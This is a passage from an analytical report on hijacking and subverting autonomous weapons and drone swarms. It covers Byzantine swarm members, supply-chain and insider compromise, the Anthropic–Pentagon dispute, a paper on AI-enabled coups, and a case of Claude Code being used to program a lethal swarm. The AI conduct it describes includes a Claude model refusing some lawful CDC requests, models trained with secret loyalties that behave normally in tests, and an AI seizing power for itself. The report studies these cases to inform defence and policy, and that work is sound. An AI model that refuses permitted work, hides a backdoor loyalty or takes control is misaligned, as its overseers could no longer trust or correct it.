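The researchers simulated 200 honest robots and 100 Byzantine ones following a moving target. Within a few hundred time steps, every honest robot had blocklisted all the Byzantine robots, and tracking was then nearly error-free. A trimmed average set to withstand 100 Byzantine robots would have required each robot to have 201 neighbours, and with that setting news of the target's movements could not spread in the simulation. Set to withstand only 15, it let part of the swarm follow the target but never removed the Byzantine robots' influence. The blocklist also needs only one honest observer to report a change. However, Byzantine robots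 can mislead the swarm until the accusations against them have spread, and in the worst case 100 of them could silence half the honest robots.

The scheme depends heavily on honest members never making mistaken accusations, but in war they might. A drone with a spoofed position could fly to the wrong place, find no target and accuse an honest neighbour. Its accusation would carry a valid signature. Wardega and colleagues leave mistaken accusations to future work.

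Voting avoids relying on any single accuser, but Byzantine members also get a vote. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests this with small ground robots that estimate how much of a floor is white. The robots keep a shared, tamper-resistant record, and about every eight minutes each one lists the members it suspects. Any robot on at least half the lists must leave. The Byzantine robots use the same procedure to accuse honest robots, choosing those whose estimates are closest to the average.

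The defence makes newcomers wait to vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten in these experiments. The hardest test began with 12 honest simulated robots, and two Byzantine ones joined each time the swarm expelled a member. When newcomers needed only one estimate, they soon voted out honest robots, and the Byzantine share of the swarm reached 100% in some runs. When they needed ten, the share still rose as high as 80%, but the honest robots kept control of the vote and brought the share back below 33% once new Byzantine robots stopped arriving.

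The team repeated a version of this test with eight real robots, one run for each of four settings, and the swarm shrank much as it had in simulation. Despite the long wait, the robots expelled some honest members across the experiments, especially when the Byzantine ones reported false values close to the average.

### What carries over to combat swarms

No test of these attacks or defences on an armed swarm has been made public. In the terms used earlier, misleading a swarm through its members is shown in experiment for simulated swarms and argued from design for combat swarms. Two papers that used hardware come closest. *Flocking control against the malicious agent* (2023) simulated 13 drones on a bench of small computers, where neighbours contained one misbehaving member by holding position about 12 metres from it. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous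 drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor flights of a real swarm near Bordeaux, including a test in which an extra drone acted as an intruder. An outside intruder is an easier problem than a trusted member that sends false reports.

The mathematical limits do carry over, because they don't depend on the type of machine. They are strict for swarms of the size reported in Ukraine, three to eight drones. Without signed messages, a group of three can't withstand any Byzantine member, four to six can withstand one, and seven or eight can withstand two. Losses during the mission can reduce that tolerance. If the enemy shoots down two of eight drones, the remaining six can withstand only one Byzantine member.

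Some of the problems in the research should be milder in war. An army can fix the membership of a swarm before launch and give each drone its own key, so the swarm needn't admit unknown robots the way Zakir and colleagues' swarm does. The drones in today's swarms also have less to agree on. In the Florida test, for instance, a person assigned the objectives, so a false report about the target would have had little effect, but a false position could still have disturbed the formation. Yao and colleagues' experiment is therefore the most relevant of the experiments to current swarms, provided that drones in those swarms also rely mainly on satellite navigation to stay apart.

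Defences that need time are poorly suited to combat. Voting every eight minutes is too slow when an attack may be over sooner. Trust scores discourage repeated deception, but an insider in a swarm of single-use attack drones has to deceive the others only once, just before impact. Signatures and trimmed averages suit combat better because they work immediately, though jamming reduces the number of neighbours from which each drone can receive messages.

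Human approval is a weaker check on a swarm than it may appear. An operator who sees five drones report the same target will probably take that as five independent confirmations, even if four of them adopted the fifth's estimate. A control station could show which drones detected the target with their own sensors and which are repeating a neighbour's report.

Designers could apply the same distinction inside the swarm and require each drone to confirm a target with its own camera before it strikes. A Byzantine member could still lead the others to the wrong place, but to make them strike, it would also have to deceive their target recognisers, which is harder unless they all share the same flaw. Under this rule, though, a drone could not strike a target that only its neighbours can see, and that ability is one of the main reasons for building a swarm.

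## Compromised suppliers, command software and insiders

A drone can check that an order or report comes from a genuine sender, but the check is useless if someone altered the drone's own software before delivery. An attacker who gains access to the system before launch can bypass many of the defences described so far, as can a person or company with authorised access.

### Ways in before launch

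Armed forces now get much of their technology from civilian industry. Vignard warns that they often add military-level security afterwards, so any commercial part or program may contain a planted or accidental weakness.

In the best-known wartime case of tampering with parts, thousands of pagers bought by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded in September 2024 because Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Redirecting a drone through an altered part would be harder, because whoever alters a chip has to know how the finished weapon will use it.

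Programmers also build on open-source code, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small compression program found in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding it. The backdoor had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test ones. Small onboard computers often run Linux, so a drone maker could import a similar backdoor without dealing with the attacker.

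Attackers can also compromise a trained model through its suppliers. *Cybersecurity Risks from AI–Physical Convergence*, a general review by Babanov, lists poisoned training data, ready-made models and outside code libraries as entry points for attackers, and notes that an insider could do the poisoning. An employee could instead replace the finished model.

Manufacturers sign their updates, and a well-designed drone installs only software with a valid signature. This blocks forged updates, but it fails if an intruder alters the program before the manufacturer signs it, because the altered version then carries a genuine signature. Russian intelligence did this to SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered update in 2020, and the intruders then broke into about 100 companies and nine US government agencies.

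In a similar case from the war in Ukraine, the Russian developers of "1001", software that adapts DJI camera drones for military use, said in July 2025 that intruders had broken into the servers that distribute it. According to the developers, the intruders displayed false messages on the terminals that load the software and disabled the terminals, but did not alter the software. The attack interrupted updates but did not redirect any drones.

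How many weapons an intruder can reach depends on where the intruder gets in:

| Where the intruder gets in | What the intrusion can reach |
|---|---|
| One drone's mission file | That drone |
| A unit's maintenance computer | The drones that unit services |
| A batch of parts | Every drone built with that batch |
| Training data or a finished model | Every weapon that loads that version of the model |
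| An open-source library | Every product that includes it, including those of rival manufacturers |
| The manufacturer's update system | Every weapon that installs the update |
| The control platform | Every weapon that takes orders or target data through it |

These are upper limits, since a flaw in a library has no effect on a drone that never runs the flawed code, and an attacker may not want to attack every system they can reach. The SolarWinds intruders exploited only a small share of the networks open to them because each additional victim increased the risk of discovery.

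Buying the same software for every weapon means a single compromise can affect more of them. But Vignard points out that weapons with different code are harder to test together and may interact in unexpected ways.

### What official testers found

Vignard reports that after a 2014 review of American weapons, Michael Gilmore, the director of the Pentagon's test office, concluded that nearly all the tested systems were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. He also concluded that testers were still discovering new flaws.

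The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, came to much the same conclusion in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It reported that testers had routinely found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert coins to continue. In one programme, engineers had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

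Some programme officials told the GAO that the tests were unrealistic. This criticism is fair if the testers started with access that an outside attacker would first have to gain, but an insider or a compromised supplier already has that access. The GAO also thought the testers had probably found only a fraction of the flaws, because their time and methods were limited.

These findings are old and cover large weapons programmes, not cheap attack drones. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the contracts for three of the five programmes it reviewed contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. A contractor has little reason to pay for protection that the contract doesn't mention. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, which leaves fewer staff to look for flaws in a growing number of software-driven weapons.

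### The Army's battlefield platform

The US Army is building Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for the prototype, with partners including the data analysis company Palantir. Eight weeks later, Anduril had a version working in a field test. In another exercise, soldiers already used the system to fire 26 live howitzer missions.

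On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, Chiulli thought an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log their actions. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

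Besides the code, Chiulli blamed what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, in a passage Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the Army sort the flaws and reduce them. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* adds that, according to Garciga, the Army had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work.

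These replies are plausible, since the purpose of such a review is to find flaws before soldiers depend on the system. But quick repairs don't address Chiulli's complaint about the rush. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked. The Army sees more danger in delay, and an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough".

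By August 2026, NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the Army now scans each application's code before admitting it, continues scanning it during use, and has turned away suppliers that couldn't meet the security requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically isolated it while people investigated.

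If it works as described, that is a real improvement on a system with no logs. The evidence comes from officials who were showing reporters around an exercise, and they did not say whether the isolated application had been an attack, a fault or a false alarm. Isolating an application in battle also means soldiers lose whatever it did for them. Some at the exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

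### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can search code for flaws much faster than people can, which helps both those who want to repair them and those who want to exploit them. In 2017, Vignard quoted an estimate that a typical flaw went ten months before anyone discovered and fixed it. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the competing AI systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source code, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

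AI has since improved a great deal. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave selected organisations access first so that they could fix flaws before others gained the same ability to find them.

Defenders have an advantage when they hold the source code, which is easier to search for flaws than the finished program. They can also search it before a weapon leaves the factory, while an enemy may have to capture a drone first. This advantage disappears with open-source code, because both sides can read it. AI could also help defenders with backlogs like the one Chiulli described, in which someone had to work out which of more than 600 possible flaws in three applications mattered.

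After finding a flaw, engineers have to write a fix, test that it doesn't break anything else, and install it on every weapon. Suppose AI lets both sides find a flaw within a day, but an army needs 90 days to test the fix and load it onto drones stored in crates. The enemy then has almost three months to exploit the flaw. Publishing the fix can also help the enemy, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

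AI will therefore probably help defenders most with constantly updated software, such as a command platform. It may help attackers most against weapons that sit in storage for years or are out of contact. Vignard asks whether anyone could correct a flaw in an autonomous weapon already on a long patrol without a communications link, or at least recall it or shut it down. None of these would be possible with a drone that has no receiver.

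This forecast is based mostly on how repair works. The 2026 evidence shows that AI finds many flaws in ordinary software, but no public test has compared the speed of attack and repair on a fielded drone.

### The dishonest operator

An insider can misuse a weapon without exploiting a technical flaw. In June 2017 Óscar Pérez, a Venezuelan police pilot, flew a police helicopter over Caracas and dropped grenades on the Supreme Court. The helicopter worked normally, as would an armed drone that an officer sent against a target of their own choosing.

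Autonomy increases what one insider can do. Someone trying to misuse five crewed aircraft would have to persuade or deceive five crews, any of whom might refuse or raise the alarm. One operator has already directed three armed drones in Florida and five unarmed ones in Maryland. An operator can also misuse a weapon indirectly, for example by moving the boundary of the permitted area or adding a kind of vehicle to the target list. The software would then select the victims, and the attack might look like a recognition error.

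Limits on access and good records are the basic protections, and the early NGC2 prototype lacked both. If every user can open everything, anyone with a login could misuse the system. Without records, investigators can't tell a dishonest officer from an enemy using that officer's stolen password. Requiring a second person to authorise a strike helps against a single insider, but not if the two are working together or the second person approves everything.

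Security controls also have to be usable in combat. Soldiers testing an earlier version of the NGC2 tablet had to keep typing long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, Axios reports. Commanders had the suppliers change it so that soldiers log in once and other checks run in the background. This makes soldiers less likely to try to bypass the controls, but if the background checks fail, anyone who picks up a logged-in tablet can use it with its owner's authority.

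### A supplier that can change or withdraw its model

A company that supplies an AI model has a different kind of access. It decides during training how the model will behave, it may control later versions, and it can stop selling the model. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has brought these powers before two American courts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On 24 February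 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and he designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the government.

Anthropic challenged the designation in California and Washington, under a different law in each, and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what Anthropic can and can't do to a model the military is already running. The restrictions exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. It also can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. The military version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the company can't read the scores and the monitor can't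 change what the model does.

The government first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. It later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its lawyers still argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She also doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company afterwards and was discussing work with it on Mythos.

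The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform functions the Pentagon considered necessary and the contract authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At a hearing in May, Katsas said that even without sabotage the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

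Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees" and pointed to the California ruling. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, while Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

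The two rulings differ more on the law and on how far judges should defer to the Pentagon than on the technology. As Lin found, Anthropic can't interfere with a model that the military is already running. It could still train the next version to refuse certain tasks or do them badly, and the military might not notice. In 2025, training caused a smaller problem for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests malice.

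But every AI supplier can shape its next model, so the argument against Anthropic in particular depends on its motive. The company told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which gives the Pentagon some reason to wonder what else it might do. However, a company planning secret sabotage would have had little reason to refuse openly, lose the business and offer to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has altered a model to thwart the military.

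Secretly training a model to propose different targets would be hijacking by corruption. Withdrawing a model or building refusals into it is not hijacking, because neither gives a weapon a new target, though a refusal could endanger soldiers who were counting on a strike.

The case also shows how dependent a military can become on one supplier. The Pentagon barred other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months. Hegseth had earlier threatened to use a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Such powers reduce the risk that a supplier will stop supplying the military, but the government then has to trust software updates from a company it has forced to provide them.

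### Could a small group seize power?

An insider at the top of a government or an AI company could aim for much more than one unauthorised strike. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a state, including an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can now seize power alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and many of them may refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed. If machines do the soldiers' work, that check disappears unless someone designs a replacement.

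In their account, this could happen in three ways. First, a head of state or military chief could openly commission AI systems that obey them personally, presenting this as ordinary command. Second, someone who controls an AI project could give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behave normally in tests but later obey a hidden master. This is a backdoor on a larger scale, and it could spread if these systems helped build later ones. Third, a small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack other forces' weapons or design new ones.

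The authors note that a few battalions have been enough for a coup in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a coup would not require control of the whole military. They also expect competition between states to push armies to adopt autonomous weapons before anyone has worked out whose commands those weapons should accept.

The swarms reported in combat have three to eight drones. People charge the batteries, load the explosives and repair the damage, and a drone that can destroy a vehicle can't guard a ministry or run a tax office. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup is close, but the paper is about AI more capable than people and armies that rely on it heavily. It calls for rules before armies reach that point, because the leaders who would have to accept limits may by then have the power to refuse them.

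Secret loyalties would also be hard to hide, because many engineers work on a large model and some would probably notice. Different armed services also buy weapons from different companies. The authors accept that this variety helps and recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. But it offers less protection if all the suppliers' products run through one platform. NGC2, for example, has more than 60 suppliers but a single interface built around Anduril's software.

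AI could also be trained to refuse illegal orders no matter who gives them, which would restore something like the check soldiers provide when they refuse such orders. But this would give a machine, and indirectly the company that trained it, some control over military operations, which is what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The model might also refuse a lawful order in battle, but a government that insists on complete obedience loses the check. This conflict is easier to manage if the grounds for refusal are few, public and set by legislators rather than a supplier.

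A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to control it. This would make it very easy for a system with aims of its own to take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter but wouldn't stop a reckless one, and it would make the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

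## Captured, diverted and home-built weapons

Most armed groups have nobody inside an army or its suppliers. To get a drone that can strike a target, they can take over a military one remotely, capture one and reuse it, obtain one from a state or a dealer, or build their own from civilian parts. So far they have mostly built their own or received them from friendly states.

### How armed groups got their drones

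Paterson and Khalil (2026), in *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, trace armed groups' use of drones. Hezbollah flew Iranian-made drones over Israel as early as 2004. Hamas also had Iranian help, and it copied Israeli drones that had failed or been shot down. It used more than 100 modified commercial drones in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Islamic State turned shop-bought quadcopters into bombers. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which led the overthrow of the Assad government in Syria in December 2024, set up its own drone workshops.

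None of these groups is known to have taken over a military drone in flight. The militants in Iraq who watched Predator video received the signal but did not control the aircraft. Armed groups usually have more reason than states to publicize a takeover, so the lack of any such claim is modest evidence that none has happened, though one could have stayed secret.

The table compares the four routes for a group without a state's resources. The entries are rough judgements.

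| Route | Skill | Cost | Access | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a military weapon remotely | Very high, and different for each system | Mainly specialists' time | Its link, software or supplier | Usually one weapon, more if they share a flaw |
| Capture and reuse one | Moderate to high, depending on its protection | Low | A battlefield or a stockpile | A few at a time |
| Buy one or receive it from a state | Moderate, often with training from the supplier | High, unless a sponsor pays | A willing state or dealer | Large, while the supplier cooperates |
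| Adapt or build one | Low with a pilot, high for reliable autonomy | Low per drone | Civilian shops | About 100 in one attack so far |

Remote takeover requires a lot of work for little gain. The group would have to defeat protections designed for one model, and its work might be useless against the next. Success would give it control of one drone for one flight, with whatever warhead and fuel the drone already had. A shop-bought drone is weaker, but its owner already controls where it flies.

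A group that tries to capture single-use attack drones will mostly find ones that failed, because those that work destroy themselves. The owner may also have designed the weapon to be useless to a captor. A captured drone can still be useful as a pattern to copy, as it was for Hamas.

Help from a state can make the greatest difference. In 2006 guards killed al-Qaeda attackers who tried to bomb the Saudi oil-processing plant at Abqaiq with vehicles, and the plant was unharmed. In September 2019, 25 drones and missiles evaded Saudi air defences and damaged both Abqaiq and another plant. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, claimed the attack, but O'Neill (2024) notes in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* that Iranian forces reportedly helped and may have launched it themselves.

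### Which autonomous weapons will spread

O'Neill wrote that paper with Sam Cranny-Evans and Sarah Ashbridge for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. It rates how likely different autonomous weapons are to spread and how much they would trouble Western armed forces. The research used published sources and three expert interviews, and ended in April 2023. Cranny-Evans has since joined Helsing, a company that makes military AI.

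One paper argues that even when the technology exists, a weapon spreads only if it gives its user an "adoption advantage". This means it must work at least as well as people or existing weapons, cost less, and be easy enough to develop to repay the effort. A strong army's existing weapons make that standard hard to meet. Russian gunners in Ukraine could already hit a target within five minutes of a drone spotting it, and most of that time went on loading, aiming and the shell's flight, which autonomy would hardly shorten. A weak force has fewer alternatives, and autonomy can keep its drones working when the enemy jams their links.

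The paper sorts autonomous weapons into three categories, one of which is the "minimum viable product", a basic weapon made from civilian parts and software. The authors rate its spread as very likely, especially among armed groups, criminals and weak armies. They point out that programmers are much more common than nuclear scientists, and that hobbyists have built cat flaps that recognise when a cat is bringing in prey. The introduction rates the impact as medium, but a later chapter calls it generally low when such weapons are used on a small scale. The difference seems to come from the number used, since fragile drones hardly trouble an army unless many attack at once. The authors doubt that a non-state group could prepare a very large number without attracting attention.

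"Military off the shelf" weapons are ready-made products that states and arms companies sell or give away. The authors rate their spread as highly likely, but slightly less likely than that of home-made weapons because buyers need money and a capable organisation. The impact is higher because these weapons are tougher and harder to counter. They consider Iran arguably the greatest risk because it has armed the Houthis and other groups. They also examine China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Many of these products require a person to approve each strike, but the authors warn that a skilled user might override that requirement or copy the weapon without it. They expected the war in Ukraine to speed up the spread as captured weapons reached people who could copy them.

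Developing "boutique" weapons, such as the US Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft, costs billions. Only a few states can afford them, and those states have good reason not to share them, so the paper rates their spread as relatively unlikely. But it rates their potential impact as the highest of all. A weapon that could hunt another country's nuclear forces might make that country's leaders fear a sudden attack and leave them little time to decide what to do.

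Overall, O’Neill and colleagues called the challenge to armed forces "currently manageable". They considered a complete ban impractical and recommended different measures for different weapons:

- For home-made weapons, governments should state clearly which uses are unacceptable and strengthen the criminal law on using and selling them. Controlling access is probably impossible because the knowledge is too widespread.
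- Export controls and requirements on industry should cover autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones that someone could upgrade.
- Armed forces should develop defences, including electronic warfare, and use their own purchasing requirements to influence the international debate.
- Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies should share information and equipment, because criminals may use these weapons too.

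The ratings are useful for defence planners but understate the danger to civilians. An attack with no military effect can still devastate a town, and the authors accept that someone could use a home-made weapon for an assassination or an atrocity on the scale of 9/11. Their view of what small groups can build is also out of date. They thought that small states and non-state groups probably couldn't gather enough training pictures, except for narrow tasks in easy conditions. Three years later, combat footage from Ukraine is plentiful online, and an armed group may need a weapon only for a narrow task.

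### Extremists far from a battlefield

Paterson and Khalil focus on attacks in countries at peace. They report that violent plots involving drones have become much more common over the past five years. American authorities stopped two such plots in 2024. Belgium foiled a plot against elected officials in October 2025, and a month later police in Queensland arrested seven people who had 20 kilograms of explosive material and a bomb mounted on a drone.

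The Australian Federal Police, which made the Queensland arrests, funded the project behind the brief. A police force has an interest in how serious the threat appears, though the brief states that its views are the authors' own. The plots it lists are real, but they can't show how fast the danger is growing, because police also look harder for drones than they used to.

The brief recommends national task forces to coordinate defences against drones, consistent international safety rules for manufacturers, and specific measures on 3D printing, which makes modifying a drone cheaper and easier. Its view of regulation is more hopeful than O'Neill and colleagues' view of controlling home-made weapons, but it also describes how that regulation can fail. The Chinese company DJI, which has about 70% of the consumer market, announced in November 2025 that it would stop blocking its drones from flying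 in restricted areas and would only warn users.

Both papers express doubt that small groups can easily build sophisticated autonomy. Paterson and Khalil expect domestic extremists to fall short of battlefield standards. They write that developing autonomous navigation takes advanced programming, specialist knowledge and somewhere to test it. AI can now do much of the programming, however.

### The freelancers' swarm

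Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Russia that used Claude to program a combat swarm. In mid-May 2026, the group set out to build a complete system of small explosive drones that could select and attack targets without a human decision. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and test the software and save it directly to the group's files.

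The software was meant to let the drones share information and keep working together when some failed. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. Other programs would use a camera to steer a drone into its target and trigger the detonation, or locate the operators of enemy drones. The group trained a target recogniser on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and sorted what it detected into "enemy" and "friendly". The possible targets included people. The demonstrations used a fixed strike point in Ukraine's Donetsk region.

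The group ran the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto development boards. Anthropic does not report any flights or strikes. Bench tests can show that programs run and exchange messages, but not that recognition software works in smoke or that a swarm stays coordinated under jamming.

Anthropic considers the group a small, specialised team of freelancers, not a state body. The team had ties to a regional university and also did civilian work. It claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state-backed programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, the case is better evidence of how a state can hire outsiders than of what an independent armed group can do.

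Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. It banned accounts associated with the team and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It has also introduced new filters to detect and block work on weapons. Anthropic says its bans in such cases shut down the whole operation. But a ban does not delete code that users have already saved, and the team could switch to another company's model or run one on its own computers.

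The case weakens the argument that programming is the main obstacle to home-built autonomy, but it doesn't show that amateurs can now build a swarm. Anthropic notes that the people in its weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, said its models would have been worse at optimising drone or missile software a year earlier, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

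Another case in Anthropic's report shows that good code can still be far from a working weapon. A cell in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong.

### When states reuse captured drones

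States can do more with a captured drone than most armed groups can because they have laboratories and factories. Iran displayed what it called a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials said was modelled on the RQ-170. A state can also steal a design without capturing a drone. Anthropic describes how hackers whose methods resembled those of Russian state espionage stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was made.

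Captured drones also suit a false-flag attack, which the attacker makes look like someone else's. On 6 August 2026 Lithuanian military intelligence said that Russia was considering attacks on critical infrastructure in the Baltic region with Ukrainian-made drones. The defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, confirmed the assessment to the news site 15min (Beniušis, *Karinė žvalgyba*). He said it was "likely that Russia could use Ukrainian-made drones for this purpose", but named no targets or dates, according to European Pravda's *Lithuanian intelligence* (2026). A Polish government committee had also considered a similar scenario.

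Kaunas said that Russia would aim to undermine trust in Ukraine and weaken NATO's support for it, and that there was no "direct threat" at the time (Meduza's *Lithuanian defense minister warns of possible Russian strikes on Baltic countries* (2026)). Lithuanian intelligence officials said Moscow was also motivated by a false belief that the Baltic states had let Ukraine use their airspace for attacks. Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026) adds that Russia could use parts from drones it had recovered.

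The warning followed weeks of similar ones. Lithuania had announced extra protection for its energy sites on 18 June, and in mid-July its president, Gitanas Nausėda, confirmed reports that Russia was planning something disruptive, according to LRT's *Russia planning something?* (2026).

In *A Possible Russian False-Flag Drone Operation in the Baltic States*, an analysis for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany, the Lithuanian diplomat Eitvydas Bajarūnas describes two ways Russia could carry out such an operation. It could divert a Ukrainian drone in flight, or it could repair or copy one, reprogram it and launch it itself. The second method would give Russia far more control over the target. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on defence technology, has said that Russia collects, repairs and copies fallen Ukrainian drones.

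A repaired drone launched this way would be hijacked, because Russia would choose the target of a weapon that belonged to Ukraine, while a copy would be a Russian weapon made to look Ukrainian. Investigators might not be able to tell which it was from the wreckage. They can tell from Ukrainian parts who made a drone or its components, but not who launched it. For that, they would also need radar tracks, flight data or intelligence about the launch, which take time to collect. Bajarūnas expects Russia to exploit that delay, since it can spread its own account of the attack within minutes.

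Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, dismissed the warning in a headline calling Kaunas's statement "insane", which is not a government denial. The Kremlin had earlier responded to a joint protest that the Baltic states delivered on 13 July against its claims that they had let Ukraine use their airspace. NV's *Nauseda warns Putin may plan provocations against Poland and Baltics* reports that the Kremlin said it had no plans to prove anything. That response did not address the false-flag scenario.

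Four days after the warning, Kaunas said that the wreckage found in Lithuania so far came from Ukrainian drones that Russian electronic warfare had sent off course. There was no evidence that Russia had sent them to Lithuania deliberately, though he said this did not rule out a later false-flag attack (European Pravda's *Lithuanian defence minister does not believe Russian drone incursions were deliberate provocation* (2026)).

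By late November nobody had confirmed an attack of the kind Lithuania had described. A new dispute began on the weekend of 21 November, when Russia said drones had struck the main base of its Baltic Fleet, in the Kaliningrad region. Lithuania denied any involvement, according to Jones's *Lithuania rejects claims it was involved in alleged Kaliningrad drone attack* (2026). Local authorities had reported a "suspicious object" coming from the direction of Lithuania. Lithuania's armed forces said the only confirmed fact was that air-raid sirens had sounded, and Kaunas said Lithuanian radars had detected nothing suspicious, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuania's military says Russia uses information attacks to intimidate residents* (2026). The army chief, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, would not rule out a false-flag operation.

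Bajarūnas had described a similar scenario, in which Russia attacks a site on its own territory and accuses a Baltic state of helping. The public facts don't show that this happened or that any drone struck the base, but they do show that a government can make the accusation without producing a drone. The Lithuanian warning is therefore a credible account of what Russia could do and might want to do, but the intelligence behind it remains secret, and nothing confirmed since then has supported it.

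### Is hijacking a minor route for armed groups?

For a small attack, a group has little need to hijack a drone if it can buy one in a shop and attach explosives to it. Home-building takes less skill than hijacking, and the group can practise with its own drone before using it. It may not need autonomy either, because a pilot can fly the drone unless the defenders jam the link. The records of Islamic State, Hamas and the domestic plots all support this.

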